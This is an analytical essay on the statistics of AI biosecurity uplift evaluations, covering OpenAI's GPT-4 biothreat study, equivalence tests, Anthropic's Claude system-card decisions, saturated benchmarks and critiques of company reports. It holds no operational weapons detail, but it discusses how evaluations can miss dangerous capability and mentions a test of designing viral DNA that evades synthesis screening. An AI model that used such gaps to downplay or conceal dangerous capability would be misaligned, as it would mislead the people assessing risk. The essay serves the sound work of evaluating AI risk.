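OpenAI was more careful in the body of the article than in its summary. It described the result as inconclusive and said the unrestricted GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". This fairly describes a positive but uncertain estimate.

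### The dispute over multiple tests

Whether the result was significant depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, with experts and students treated separately, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A researcher could then report a chance result as a discovery.

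The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. The correction also reduces power. The table shows approximate figures for two groups of 25 and a true gain of 0.7 standard deviations, using one-sided tests, as OpenAI did.

| Number of tests | p-value needed | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result |
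|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 27% | 0.73 |

A null result on a single test would be good evidence against a gain of that size, but after correction for 50 tests, a null result on any one of them is almost no evidence. This is because the correction makes a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely. OpenAI recognised that this is the wrong trade-off for a safety test, writing in the same article that "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives" when evaluating a model's risk.

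OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple tests. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts or to everyone. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points had only just passed an uncorrected test, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. The upper end is more than twice the gain that OpenAI called mild.

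The psychologist Gary Marcus centred a critique on this footnote. He argued that the correction suits a researcher who tests many possible relationships without a hypothesis. OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and one test of total accuracy would have answered it. Marcus thought OpenAI had done the reverse of p-hacking (trying many tests until one comes out significant), probably by accident.

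Marcus is right on the main point. Correcting for 50 tests makes sense for deciding at which stages GPT-4 helps, but it is a poor way to decide whether GPT-4 helps at all. OpenAI could fairly answer that choosing the total score after seeing the data would also have been a form of selection. Naming one main test before the study begins avoids both problems, and Marcus recommended doing this with a larger group of experts.

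Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and Marcus compared this with tossing five tails in a row, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to have abler people would tend to lead on all of them. Marcus also pointed out that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. But chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time. Corrections for multiple tests are also meant to discourage singling out one striking result from five tasks.

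Even a statistically significant result wouldn't have shown whether the uplift was large enough to matter. Marcus thought 0.88 points was "a lot", while OpenAI called it mild, and neither supported that description with a margin derived from the likely harm. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to the critique.

### How others retold the findings

News coverage tended to make both findings sound firmer. Bloomberg, as quoted by Marcus, reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats, although the finding was about scores on written questions. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the extra risk as "negligible" and GPT-4 as "no more risky than online search". OpenAI had found higher average scores with GPT-4 in both groups, so its study did not support treating GPT-4 and online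 search as equal.

DailyAI told readers that RAND's evidence showed ChatGPT wouldn't tell them anything they couldn't Google. RAND had kept the names of its two models secret, so readers couldn't know whether ChatGPT was one of them. The Verge read more closely and, in a passage quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, pointed out the footnote about total accuracy.

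Specialists simplified the results too. OpenAI's article said RAND had concluded that language models do not increase access to information, though RAND had scored attack plans. Walsh warned against treating either study as conclusive, but introduced them by saying they had concluded that a chatbot "did not give users an edge". That summary omits a gain of nearly a full point among the experts in OpenAI's study.

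### What later trials found

Trials of newer models, such as Anthropic's 2025 planning trial and Zhang and colleagues' trial with novices, found larger effects on written work. In the laboratory, Active Site again found no significant difference in its main outcome.

These results show how quickly a null result can go out of date. They don't prove that the 2024 studies were wrong about the models they tested, because the models improved a great deal in between and the tasks were different. Within about two years, RAND itself published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that current models do raise the risk and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. The paper draws on past cases, including that of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive,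 and includes no new trial.

METR recommends running randomised trials about every six months, separately from companies' release schedules, which leave too little time for long studies. One Active Site trial took more than a year, so several teams would have to work in parallel to keep up that pace.

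## Showing that uplift is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference, while an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the uplift is large enough to matter. The company has to collect enough evidence to reject that second assumption, so running too small a trial makes its claim harder to support rather than easier.

### How the test works

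The evaluator sets the margin before seeing any results. The starting hypothesis is that the true uplift ratio is at least as large as the margin. After the trial, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the ratio and rejects the hypothesis only if the interval's upper limit is below the margin.

In the invented trial, the ratio was 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.85. The company can therefore call the uplift too small to matter with a margin of 3, but not with a margin of 2. A p-value gives the same answer. On the logarithmic scale, the distance from the estimate to a margin of 3 is

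(ln 3 − ln 1.4) ÷ 0.363 ≈ 2.10 standard errors.

If the true ratio were 3, an estimate this low would occur only about 1.8% of the time. With a margin of 2, the estimate is 0.98 standard errors below the margin, and the chance of one this low is 16%, far too high to reject a true ratio of 2.

An evaluator who uses a 95% interval accepts a 2.5% chance of clearing a model whose true ratio is exactly at the margin. Researchers often accept a 5% chance instead, which corresponds to a 90% interval. In this example, a 90% interval would lower the upper limit from 2.85 to 2.54, so the evaluator should choose the interval in advance too.

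The full procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. Researchers set a lower and an upper bound, usually inverses of each other (1/3 and 3, for instance). They test separately whether the effect is above the lower bound and below the upper one, and declare equivalence only if both tests succeed. This suits a company copying a biological drug, because the copy should be neither weaker nor stronger than the original.

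For misuse, only the upper test matters. If the margin is 2 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.5, the full procedure fails because the model may have cut people's success rate by more than half. But a model that makes attackers worse at their task is not a danger. A very low ratio is still worth investigating because the model may have refused requests or participants may have used the model badly.

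Equivalence tests and ordinary significance tests check different things, so a result can pass both, either one or neither. The intervals below use a margin of 2, and the top two come from the invented trial and a version of it ten times as large.

| 95% interval for the ratio | Ordinary test | Is the uplift below the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 to 2.85 | No significant difference | Unknown |
| 1.12 to 1.75 | Significant uplift | Yes |
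| 0.80 to 1.60 | No significant difference | Yes |
| 1.30 to 2.90 | Significant uplift | Unknown |
| 2.30 to 4.10 | Significant uplift | No |

### Lessons from drug trials

Drug regulators have used tests of this kind for decades. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers a case very close to uplift, which it calls non-inferior safety. The aim is to show that a new drug doesn't raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount.

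Drug companies can justify a margin statistically or clinically. The statistical justification applies when a new drug is tested against an old one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In the agency's example, earlier trials showed that the old drug beat placebo by 10 to 16 points, so a new drug that is less than 10 points worse should still beat placebo. A margin of 4 points would preserve at least 60% of the old drug's benefit. The clinical justification depends on how much worse a result patients could reasonably accept.

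EFSPI (2025), which represents statisticians in the European drug industry, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require only the statistical margin as proof that a drug works. It called the clinical judgement about how much benefit to preserve subjective and probably often "not well-understood". That complaint is fair, but AI companies can't avoid a similar judgement by relying on a statistical margin alone, because no earlier trials show how much uplift is harmless. To set an uplift margin, they have to estimate the harm and decide how much of it to tolerate.

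In its older guideline, the European Medicines Agency wrote that no rule for choosing a margin could cover every clinical situation. Fixed rules can also have odd effects. From the 1990s, most antibiotic trials submitted to the FDA used a margin that allowed the new drug to be worse by a larger amount when cure rates were lower. The margin was 15 percentage points if the better drug cured 80–89% of patients, and 20 points if it cured 70–79%.

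The European Medicines Agency also warns against several ways of getting a lenient margin, and each has an obvious counterpart in AI testing:

- A company may find that a trial of affordable size can't rule out a relevant difference, and pick a margin that the trial can meet. The agency calls this an "arbitrary achievable margin" and wants the company to admit that it can't demonstrate what it hoped to. An AI company would be doing the same if it chose a ratio of 5 because ten people per group could never rule out 2.
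- A company may argue for a wider margin because it expects the drug to have other advantages. The agency allows those advantages to count in the final decision, once trials have demonstrated them, but not in the margin. By the same reasoning, a model's expected benefits to medicine belong in the decision about release.
- A company may run a trial to show that its drug is better, fail, and then announce that the drug is at least no worse. The agency rarely accepts this, because the company probably had no suitable margin beforehand and may have chosen one to fit the data.

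Careless work is also a problem because it can hide a real difference. The agency uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Poor assay sensitivity makes it harder for a company to show that its drug works in an ordinary trial, but in an equivalence trial it makes the two groups look alike, which is the result the company wants. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot had poor assay sensitivity because everyone did well, which left little room for a helpful model to improve the results.

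Drug researchers address this problem by adding a placebo group to a trial that compares a new drug with an old one, so they can check that the old drug beats the placebo as expected. An uplift trial could similarly include a group that gets help from a human tutor. If the tutored group did no better than the control group, the trial would be too insensitive to show that the model provides no meaningful uplift.

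### What Vaccaro and colleagues propose

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science", because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to recruit enough people to have 95% power, instead of the usual 80%, to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If the result is not significant, they want researchers to follow it with an equivalence test against bounds specified in advance.

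These proposals fit together well because a trial with 95% power to detect a ratio of 5 will rule out that ratio, or come close, whenever its result is non-significant. In such a trial, the logarithm of 5 is about 3.6 standard errors from zero. A non-significant estimate is at most 1.96 standard errors above zero, so its upper 95% confidence limit is at most 3.92 standard errors above zero, which is a ratio of about 5.8. With 80% power, the upper limit could be as high as 9.5.

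The advice to run an equivalence test after a non-significant result is sound only if the equivalence margin was fixed in advance, because drug regulators distrust similar attempts to rescue a failed trial. Researchers should also run the test when the uplift is significant, since a large trial can show that a model helps, but by less than the margin.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend correcting leniently for multiple tests and publishing both the raw and the corrected p-values. Equivalence tests sometimes need no correction. If a company has to show that uplift is below the margin on all five of its tasks, for example, each extra task makes the claim harder to establish. A correction is needed if the company can base its claim on whichever task passes.

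Researchers can prove that they set the margin before collecting data by registering their plans in advance. Public registration could reveal dangerous details, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep restricted registries and have independent experts review each study's methods beforehand. This would also address companies' stated reason for keeping some thresholds secret, because the institute could confirm to outsiders that a margin existed before the trial without showing them the details.

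*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter p-value threshold of 0.005. In an equivalence test, this threshold instead makes the claim of safety harder to establish, because the company must use a wider confidence interval.

### The laboratory trial against three margins

In Active Site's laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the uplift ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The table compares the interval's upper limit with margins of 2, 2.8 and 5, and includes the upper limits from the same method at two other levels of strictness.

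| Chance of wrongly clearing a model at the margin | Upper limit | Margin of 2 | Margin of 2.8 | Margin of 5 |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 2.5% (95% interval) | 2.62 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.5% | 3.6 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

So the trial can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, but it does rule out a fivefold rise, even at the strictest level. The pass at 2.8 is fragile. If one more person with models had succeeded, the upper limit of the 95% interval would have been about 3.1. The simpler logarithmic method used for the invented trial gives a limit of 2.83, which would also fail. Active Site's method is more reliable when successes are this rare, but the difference shows why the European Medicines Agency wants researchers to choose the method before they see the data. Leaving out the 25 people who missed too many sessions only moves the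 limit from 2.62 to 2.64.

All three margins were also set for other purposes. Anthropic derived 2.8 and 5 for a real-world trial and then applied them to written plans, and it used 2 as a warning sign when experts wrote a virology protocol. None was set for completing three harmless tasks in a well-equipped laboratory. Active Site designed the study as a superiority trial, which tests whether models help. Treating it now as proof that they don't help much is the kind of switch regulators discourage. The comparison still shows how large an uplift the data can exclude.

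Active Site's pooled estimate for success at a single typical task was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site concluded from this estimate that the data exclude average effects above about 2.6 for one task. The upper limit for completing all three core tasks is also 2.62, by coincidence.

A limit on a model's effect on one task can allow a much larger effect on a whole project. If a model multiplied the success rate by 2.62 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 18. To keep the combined ratio below 2.8, the ratio at each step would have to stay below about 1.41. Real steps are not independent, because a skilled person tends to do well at all of them. Active Site's pooled estimate for the three core tasks together has an upper limit of only 2.35, which is the relevant limit for a margin that applies to the whole sequence.

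### The planning trial and an undefined figure

In the planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic compared the measured ratios, 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, with its threshold of 2.8. An equivalence test would instead compare the upper limits of the ratios' confidence intervals, which Anthropic did not publish. It reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. It did not define the plus-or-minus figures, either with these results or in its later article about the trial.

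The figures could be standard deviations of individual scores, standard errors of each average, or half-widths of 95% intervals, which are 1.96 standard errors. With groups of 8 to 10 people, it makes a large difference which of these they are.

If *m* is a group's average and *s* is the standard error of that average, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²],

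where 1 stands for the group with the model and 0 for the control group. Suppose the figures are 95% half-widths. The standard errors are then 11 ÷ 1.96 = 5.6 points for Sonnet 4 and 13 ÷ 1.96 = 6.6 points for the control group. The formula gives

√[(5.6/42)² + (6.6/25)²] ≈ 0.30.

The interval extends 1.96 × 0.30, or about 0.58, on either side of ln 1.70, which is 0.53. As a ratio, it runs from 0.95 to 3.0. The other intervals in the table come from the same formula. If the published figures are read as standard deviations, each standard error is a third of the published figure, assuming nine people in each group.

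| Meaning of the plus-or-minus figure | Opus 4: 95% interval | Sonnet 4: 95% interval | Is Sonnet 4 below 2.8? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% half-width | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 | Not shown |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 | Not shown |

However the figures are interpreted, the upper limit for Opus 4 is well above 2.8. Anthropic was therefore right not to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for novices, even though the measured ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic did rule this out for Sonnet 4, but the trial supports that decision only if the figures are standard deviations.

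The standard-error reading is very unlikely. With nine people, it would mean that the control group's scores had a standard deviation of 39 points. The maximum possible for an average of 25% is about 43, which requires a quarter of the group to score 100% and the rest to score zero. Scores that close to all-or-nothing are very unlikely in a trial that gave partial credit and in which every plan had critical failures.

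Two pieces of evidence favour the half-width reading over the standard deviation. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of harmful requests. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result at that rate would be about 12 points, so the 0.30 must describe uncertainty in the average. A table by Vaccaro and colleagues also lists the uplift from Opus 4 as significant but not that from Sonnet 4. This fits the half-width reading, in which only Sonnet 4's interval includes 1. If the figures were standard deviations, both results would be significant. But different teams may have written the two parts of the card, and Vaccaro and colleagues may have judged significance from the same ambiguous figures.

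If the half-width reading is right, Sonnet 4's upper limit was only slightly above the threshold. With a 5% chance of error instead of 2.5%, the limit would be 2.77, just below the threshold. A result that close could change with the exact group sizes or a correction for small samples.

The Sonnet 4 trial may also have underestimated the uplift, because Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model that it described as "likely less capable". Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. It also had other evidence, including expert probing by Deloitte, which found Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model and clearly less capable than Opus 4. Together these findings made a reasonable case for the decision, but the uplift trial alone did not establish that Sonnet 4's uplift was below 2.8.

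### The probability that uplift exceeds the margin

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the uplift is too large, which a company's managers would most like to know and which a confidence interval doesn't provide. The researcher begins with a prior, a range of plausible uplifts with a probability attached to each, and updates it with the trial's data. The result might be a 3% probability that the ratio exceeds 2. A company could set a limit in advance, such as 5%, and claim that uplift is too small to matter only if the probability falls below it.

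The answer depends on the prior, especially in a small trial. The table shows the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 in the invented trial of 100 people and in a version enlarged to 1,000, both with a measured ratio of 1.4.

| Belief before the trial | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---:|---:|
| No view about the ratio | 16% | 0.1% |
| Probably between 0.5 and 2, centred on 1 | 2% | 0.02% |
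| Probably between 1.3 and 5, centred on 2.5 | 41% | 0.3% |

After a trial of 100 people, a company that expected no uplift could conclude that uplift was too small to matter, while a critic who expected a lot would put the odds at almost even. They would agree if the trial had 1,000 people. Researchers should therefore choose their prior before the trial and show how the answer changes under other priors. Several trials have found substantial uplift on written tasks, so a prior centred on no effect would now be hard to defend for those tasks.

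The 16% in the top row equals the p-value for a margin of 2 because, with an uninformative prior, the Bayesian probability and the equivalence test's p-value are the same in simple cases like this one. For the planning trial, the same approach gives a probability that the true ratio exceeds 2.8 of about 36% for Opus 4 and 5% for Sonnet 4 on the half-width reading, and 29% and 0.5% on the standard-deviation reading. The Opus 4 result depends little on which reading is used, and even 29% is far too high to support a claim of safety.

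Active Site used weakly informative priors, which discourage extreme estimates but otherwise have little effect on the results, and got broadly similar pooled results from four versions of its analysis. It published the probability that models helped at all (85.5% for a typical task and 77.8% for the core sequence), but not the probability that the ratio exceeded a particular margin. Readers can roughly estimate that second probability from the published intervals if they assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

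| Margin | Typical single task: probability that the ratio is higher | All three core tasks: probability that the ratio is higher |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85% | 78% |
| 2 | 13% | 7% |
| 2.8 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The top row nearly matches the published probabilities, so the approximation is probably good. These numbers are more informative than "no significant difference". Models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, might have doubled their success, and almost certainly did not multiply it by five. Active Site has published its analysis code, so other researchers could calculate the exact probabilities for any margin.

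A Bayesian analysis also gives an average over all the plausible ratios, which is needed to estimate expected deaths. In the invented world with 100 expected deaths a year and a tolerable increase of 200, an average ratio of 1.42 would add 42 expected deaths a year. The average accounts for the small chance of a very large uplift, whereas the probability of exceeding a margin counts a ratio of 3 and a ratio of 30 as equally bad.

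### Whether the samples are too large

The main practical objection to equivalence tests is that they need more people than anyone can recruit. Sometimes they do. For a pass-or-fail task, the number needed in each group is about

13 × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₀)/p₀] ÷ (ln M − ln U)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the true success rates with and without the model, M is the margin and U is the true ratio. The 13 is (1.96 + 1.645)², which allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the margin and a 95% chance of clearing one whose true ratio is U. The table gives the result for a margin of 2.8.

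| True uplift ratio | People per group if 25% pass without the model | People per group if 6.6% pass without the model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 74 | 347 |
| 1.4 | 132 | 649 |
| 2 | 460 | 2,380 |

If the model gives no uplift and a quarter of the control group can do the task, a trial needs 74 people per group to show that uplift is too small to matter, slightly fewer than Active Site recruited. At the success rate Active Site observed, it would need 347 per group. At the same cost per person, that larger trial would cost roughly $8.6 million, which is expensive for a small nonprofit but possible for several large companies together.

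Written trials with partial credit need far fewer people. On the half-width reading of Anthropic's figures, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points in the control group and 17 points with Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4's true ratio is 1.7, the number needed to show that it is below 2.8 is

13 × [(20/25)² + (17/42)²] ÷ (ln 2.8 − ln 1.7)² ≈ 42 people per group.

That is 84 people for two days each, about four or five times as many as Anthropic had in those two groups. A company that spends months testing a model could reasonably run a trial of that size.

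Drug regulators make some allowance when the trials they want are too large to run. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's view that two very large trials may be infeasible, and that one may be persuasive if its result is statistically strong and other relevant information supports it. An AI company could likewise combine one good trial with expert probing and results from related tasks. But the FDA's flexibility is about the number of trials, and doesn't allow a company to treat an inconclusive result as proof.

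The required sample grows rapidly as the true ratio approaches the margin. If Opus 4's true ratio is 2.53, showing that it is below 2.8 would take more than 900 people per group. No company is likely to run a planning trial that large to establish that a model is barely acceptable. Adding safeguards is cheaper, and Anthropic did that for Opus 4.

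## Ruling out danger from test scores and expert opinion

Most new models never get their own uplift trial. Anthropic says it may skip trials for models that don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. Companies usually run less expensive tests instead. They give the model tasks that are related to the dangerous work but easier, and reason that a model that can't do these tasks can't give dangerous help. Once a model can do them all, the company has to ask specialists how much the model would help an attacker.

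### Why low scores are more informative

The argument starts from an ability that a dangerous model would need. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on basic analysis of DNA and RNA data. It thought a model that couldn't speed up experts at basic biology tasks was unlikely to reach its higher threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. People with relevant doctorates had scored 0.623 on part of the test, so a much lower score from the model would have been reassuring, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 on the same questions. Anthropic treated this only as an early sign of increasing ability, which is fair, because a model can be good at routine data analysis and still be little use for making a weapon.

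Bayes' rule shows how lopsided this kind of evidence is. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The table uses invented pass rates to give the probability of danger after the model fails or passes a test.

| Kind of test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
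|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Useful for ruling out danger | 95% | 60% | 11% | 61% |
| Saturated | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Dangerous models often fail it | 70% | 60% | 43% | 54% |

Failing the useful test cuts the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to 11%, while passing raises it only to 61%. As models improve, nearly all of them pass, whether or not they are dangerous, so the result carries no information. In the bottom row, even a low score is barely reassuring, which is a worse problem for a company that wants to claim its model is safe.

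A dangerous model may fail a test that measures an ability an attacker doesn't need from the model. Anthropic has used four of LAB-Bench's sets of research questions, and counted its threshold as reached only if a model matched humans on all four. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 matched or beat humans on three sets but did much worse on the fourth, which asks about figures in scientific papers, so the model was below the threshold. But a person working with the model can look at the figures. Ho and Berg raise a similar objection to another of the four sets, in which the model has to find an error that the test's designers put into a published laboratory procedure. An attacker could look up the correct procedure.

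Poor elicitation also makes dangerous models fail. Anthropic guards against this by testing several versions of a model, some without safeguards, and giving decision-makers all the scores. Scores also depend on how Anthropic counts repeated attempts. On a set of unusual problems about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. That is reasonable when answers are hard to check, but if an attacker can easily try out each one, the higher score is closer to how much the model would help.

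### Test scores in the Claude 4 decision

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shows how Anthropic combined such results to decide whether each model had reached its threshold for helping novices. Besides the small planning trial described earlier, Anthropic had results from automated tests, most of which it used to rule out danger.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
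| First long virology task | Rule-out below 0.50, rule-in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Rule-out below 0.50, rule-in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 0.221 | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Close |

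The two long tasks have separate thresholds for ruling danger out and ruling it in, and Anthropic's own rules require additional evaluation when a score falls between them. Both of Sonnet 4's scores did. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which was true but only meant that the tests hadn't shown the model to be dangerous. Anthropic's stated aim for Sonnet 4 was to rule out the novice threshold, which required scores below 0.50.

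On the questions about biological weapons, both models came out ahead of the experts on 17 of 33, ten short of the threshold of 27. This gap is less reassuring than it seems, because the threshold is very demanding. If ties were rare, a model exactly as good as the experts would come out ahead on about half of the questions, and its chance of reaching 27 by luck would be about 1 in 6,000. So a model with an expert's knowledge would almost always stay below a threshold that is supposed to rule out meaningful help to someone with an undergraduate degree. The models' scores suggest that they knew about as much as the experts did.

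Anthropic also considered the scoring unreliable, because people had graded the answers. Two older models had scored 18, slightly better than Opus 4. The test can't have influenced the decision much, because Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored the same and Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the stronger safeguards. None of the automated tests in the table gives a convincing reason to rule out novice uplift from Sonnet 4. The case for ruling it out depended on the planning trial and the Deloitte specialists.

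### What should happen after a model passes

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. Anthropic also declared a coding test saturated, in which the model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The coding test was meant to rule out that a model could do software jobs that take two to eight hours by itself, and the threshold was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%).

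A company can accurately call these tests saturated, but it then has a weaker case for safety than before. It can assume that the model has reached the capability threshold and add safeguards, or it can look for new evidence, such as an uplift trial or a harder test with a threshold fixed in advance. It shouldn't drop the saturated tests and judge the model on the rest. Suppose a new model passes six of a company's ten tests. If the company retires those six, it can truthfully report that the model is below the threshold on every test in use, and it can do the same after each release until no tests are left.

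Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 and now treats its strongest models as able to help novices, so a saturated test of that ability no longer changes its decisions much. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic left out the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. It also dropped a set of computational biology tasks because of problems with their instructions and scoring. It said the omitted tests had played only a very limited role in earlier decisions.

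Tests stopped being able to rule out danger sooner for automated AI research, which has its own capability threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6. Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher. In a similar survey about Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought it already could, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so with three months of improvements to its tooling. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Such discussions are useful only if Anthropic questions the reassuring answers as closely as the alarming ones.

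A company can also keep a test and change what counts as a worrying result. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design viral DNA that would work and get past the safety screening used by DNA suppliers. In 2025, the threshold was success with a single pathogen against several screening methods. By September 2026, even the "low concern" level required success with all ten pathogens in the test. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of the ten, so Anthropic reported that it was below the low-concern level. Under the older rule, the same result would at least have come close to the threshold. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the grading shows whether a design would work. That is a good reason, but it also makes the test's reassuring results doubtful.

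On a test of running online influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 also scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets. This is correct, since a high score on such a weak test doesn't show whether the model has reached the threshold. A better test would need human participants.

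In computer security, Anthropic no longer bases its case for release on low scores. In May 2025, it wrote that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did not show catastrophically risky abilities in this area. By June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of the recent Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Mythos 5.1 did at least as well in September. Anthropic released that model to the public as Fable 5.1, with filters that block risky requests and, by its own account, some harmless ones. It chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. This is a reasonable response to high scores, since the company doesn't claim that the model is harmless. The argument for release depends on how well the filters work, which tests of the model's ability don't measure.

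### What company reports leave out

Outsiders have examined these arguments mainly through the companies' own reports. In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently published nothing. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous".

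They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the widely used sets because it covers practical problems that textbooks don't. They also said it wasn't saturated yet, although Anthropic had declared it saturated a month earlier. Both statements can be true because models were still far from a perfect score, so the test could measure further progress, but they had already outscored the experts, so it could no longer rule out danger.

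Ho and Berg did not think that high scores proved the models dangerous. Written tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics emphasise most. They thought the published evaluations gave no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but that the danger was plausible enough to largely justify Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4. An evaluator whose test is saturated should likewise treat the danger as plausible but unproven.

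Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked how the reports described each automated test of chemical or biological ability against STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know to interpret a result. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report included at least some of the information. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

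Two of their examples show how an omission can hide a warning. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison.) In the other example, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden the improvement.

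The most serious gap was that none of the three reports gave a concrete account of what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, which Reed and colleagues credit, but did not explain how the results would combine. Sonnet 4, for example, scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks and above the experts on a third test, and Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the novice threshold. A reader can't tell whether one or three more high scores would have changed that conclusion.

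The companies answer that no formula can replace judgement. Anthropic says its test thresholds are a "useful reference point" and that its chief executive and the official responsible for its safety policy decide based on all the evidence. OpenAI sets what it calls indicative thresholds internally, and has acknowledged that test results are a lower bound on what a model might be able to do. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that a company publish in advance examples of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, which it could revise later. That seems a modest request, since a company that can't name any such results can't claim that its tests ruled anything out.

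The review has limits. The reviewers helped write STREAM, and they left out uplift trials and expert probing, which mattered more than the question sets in the decision on Claude 4. They did send their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered the objections before finishing. All three reports are more than a year old, and Anthropic has since published a rule for its expert ratings that is roughly what the reviewers wanted.

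### Trials with specialists

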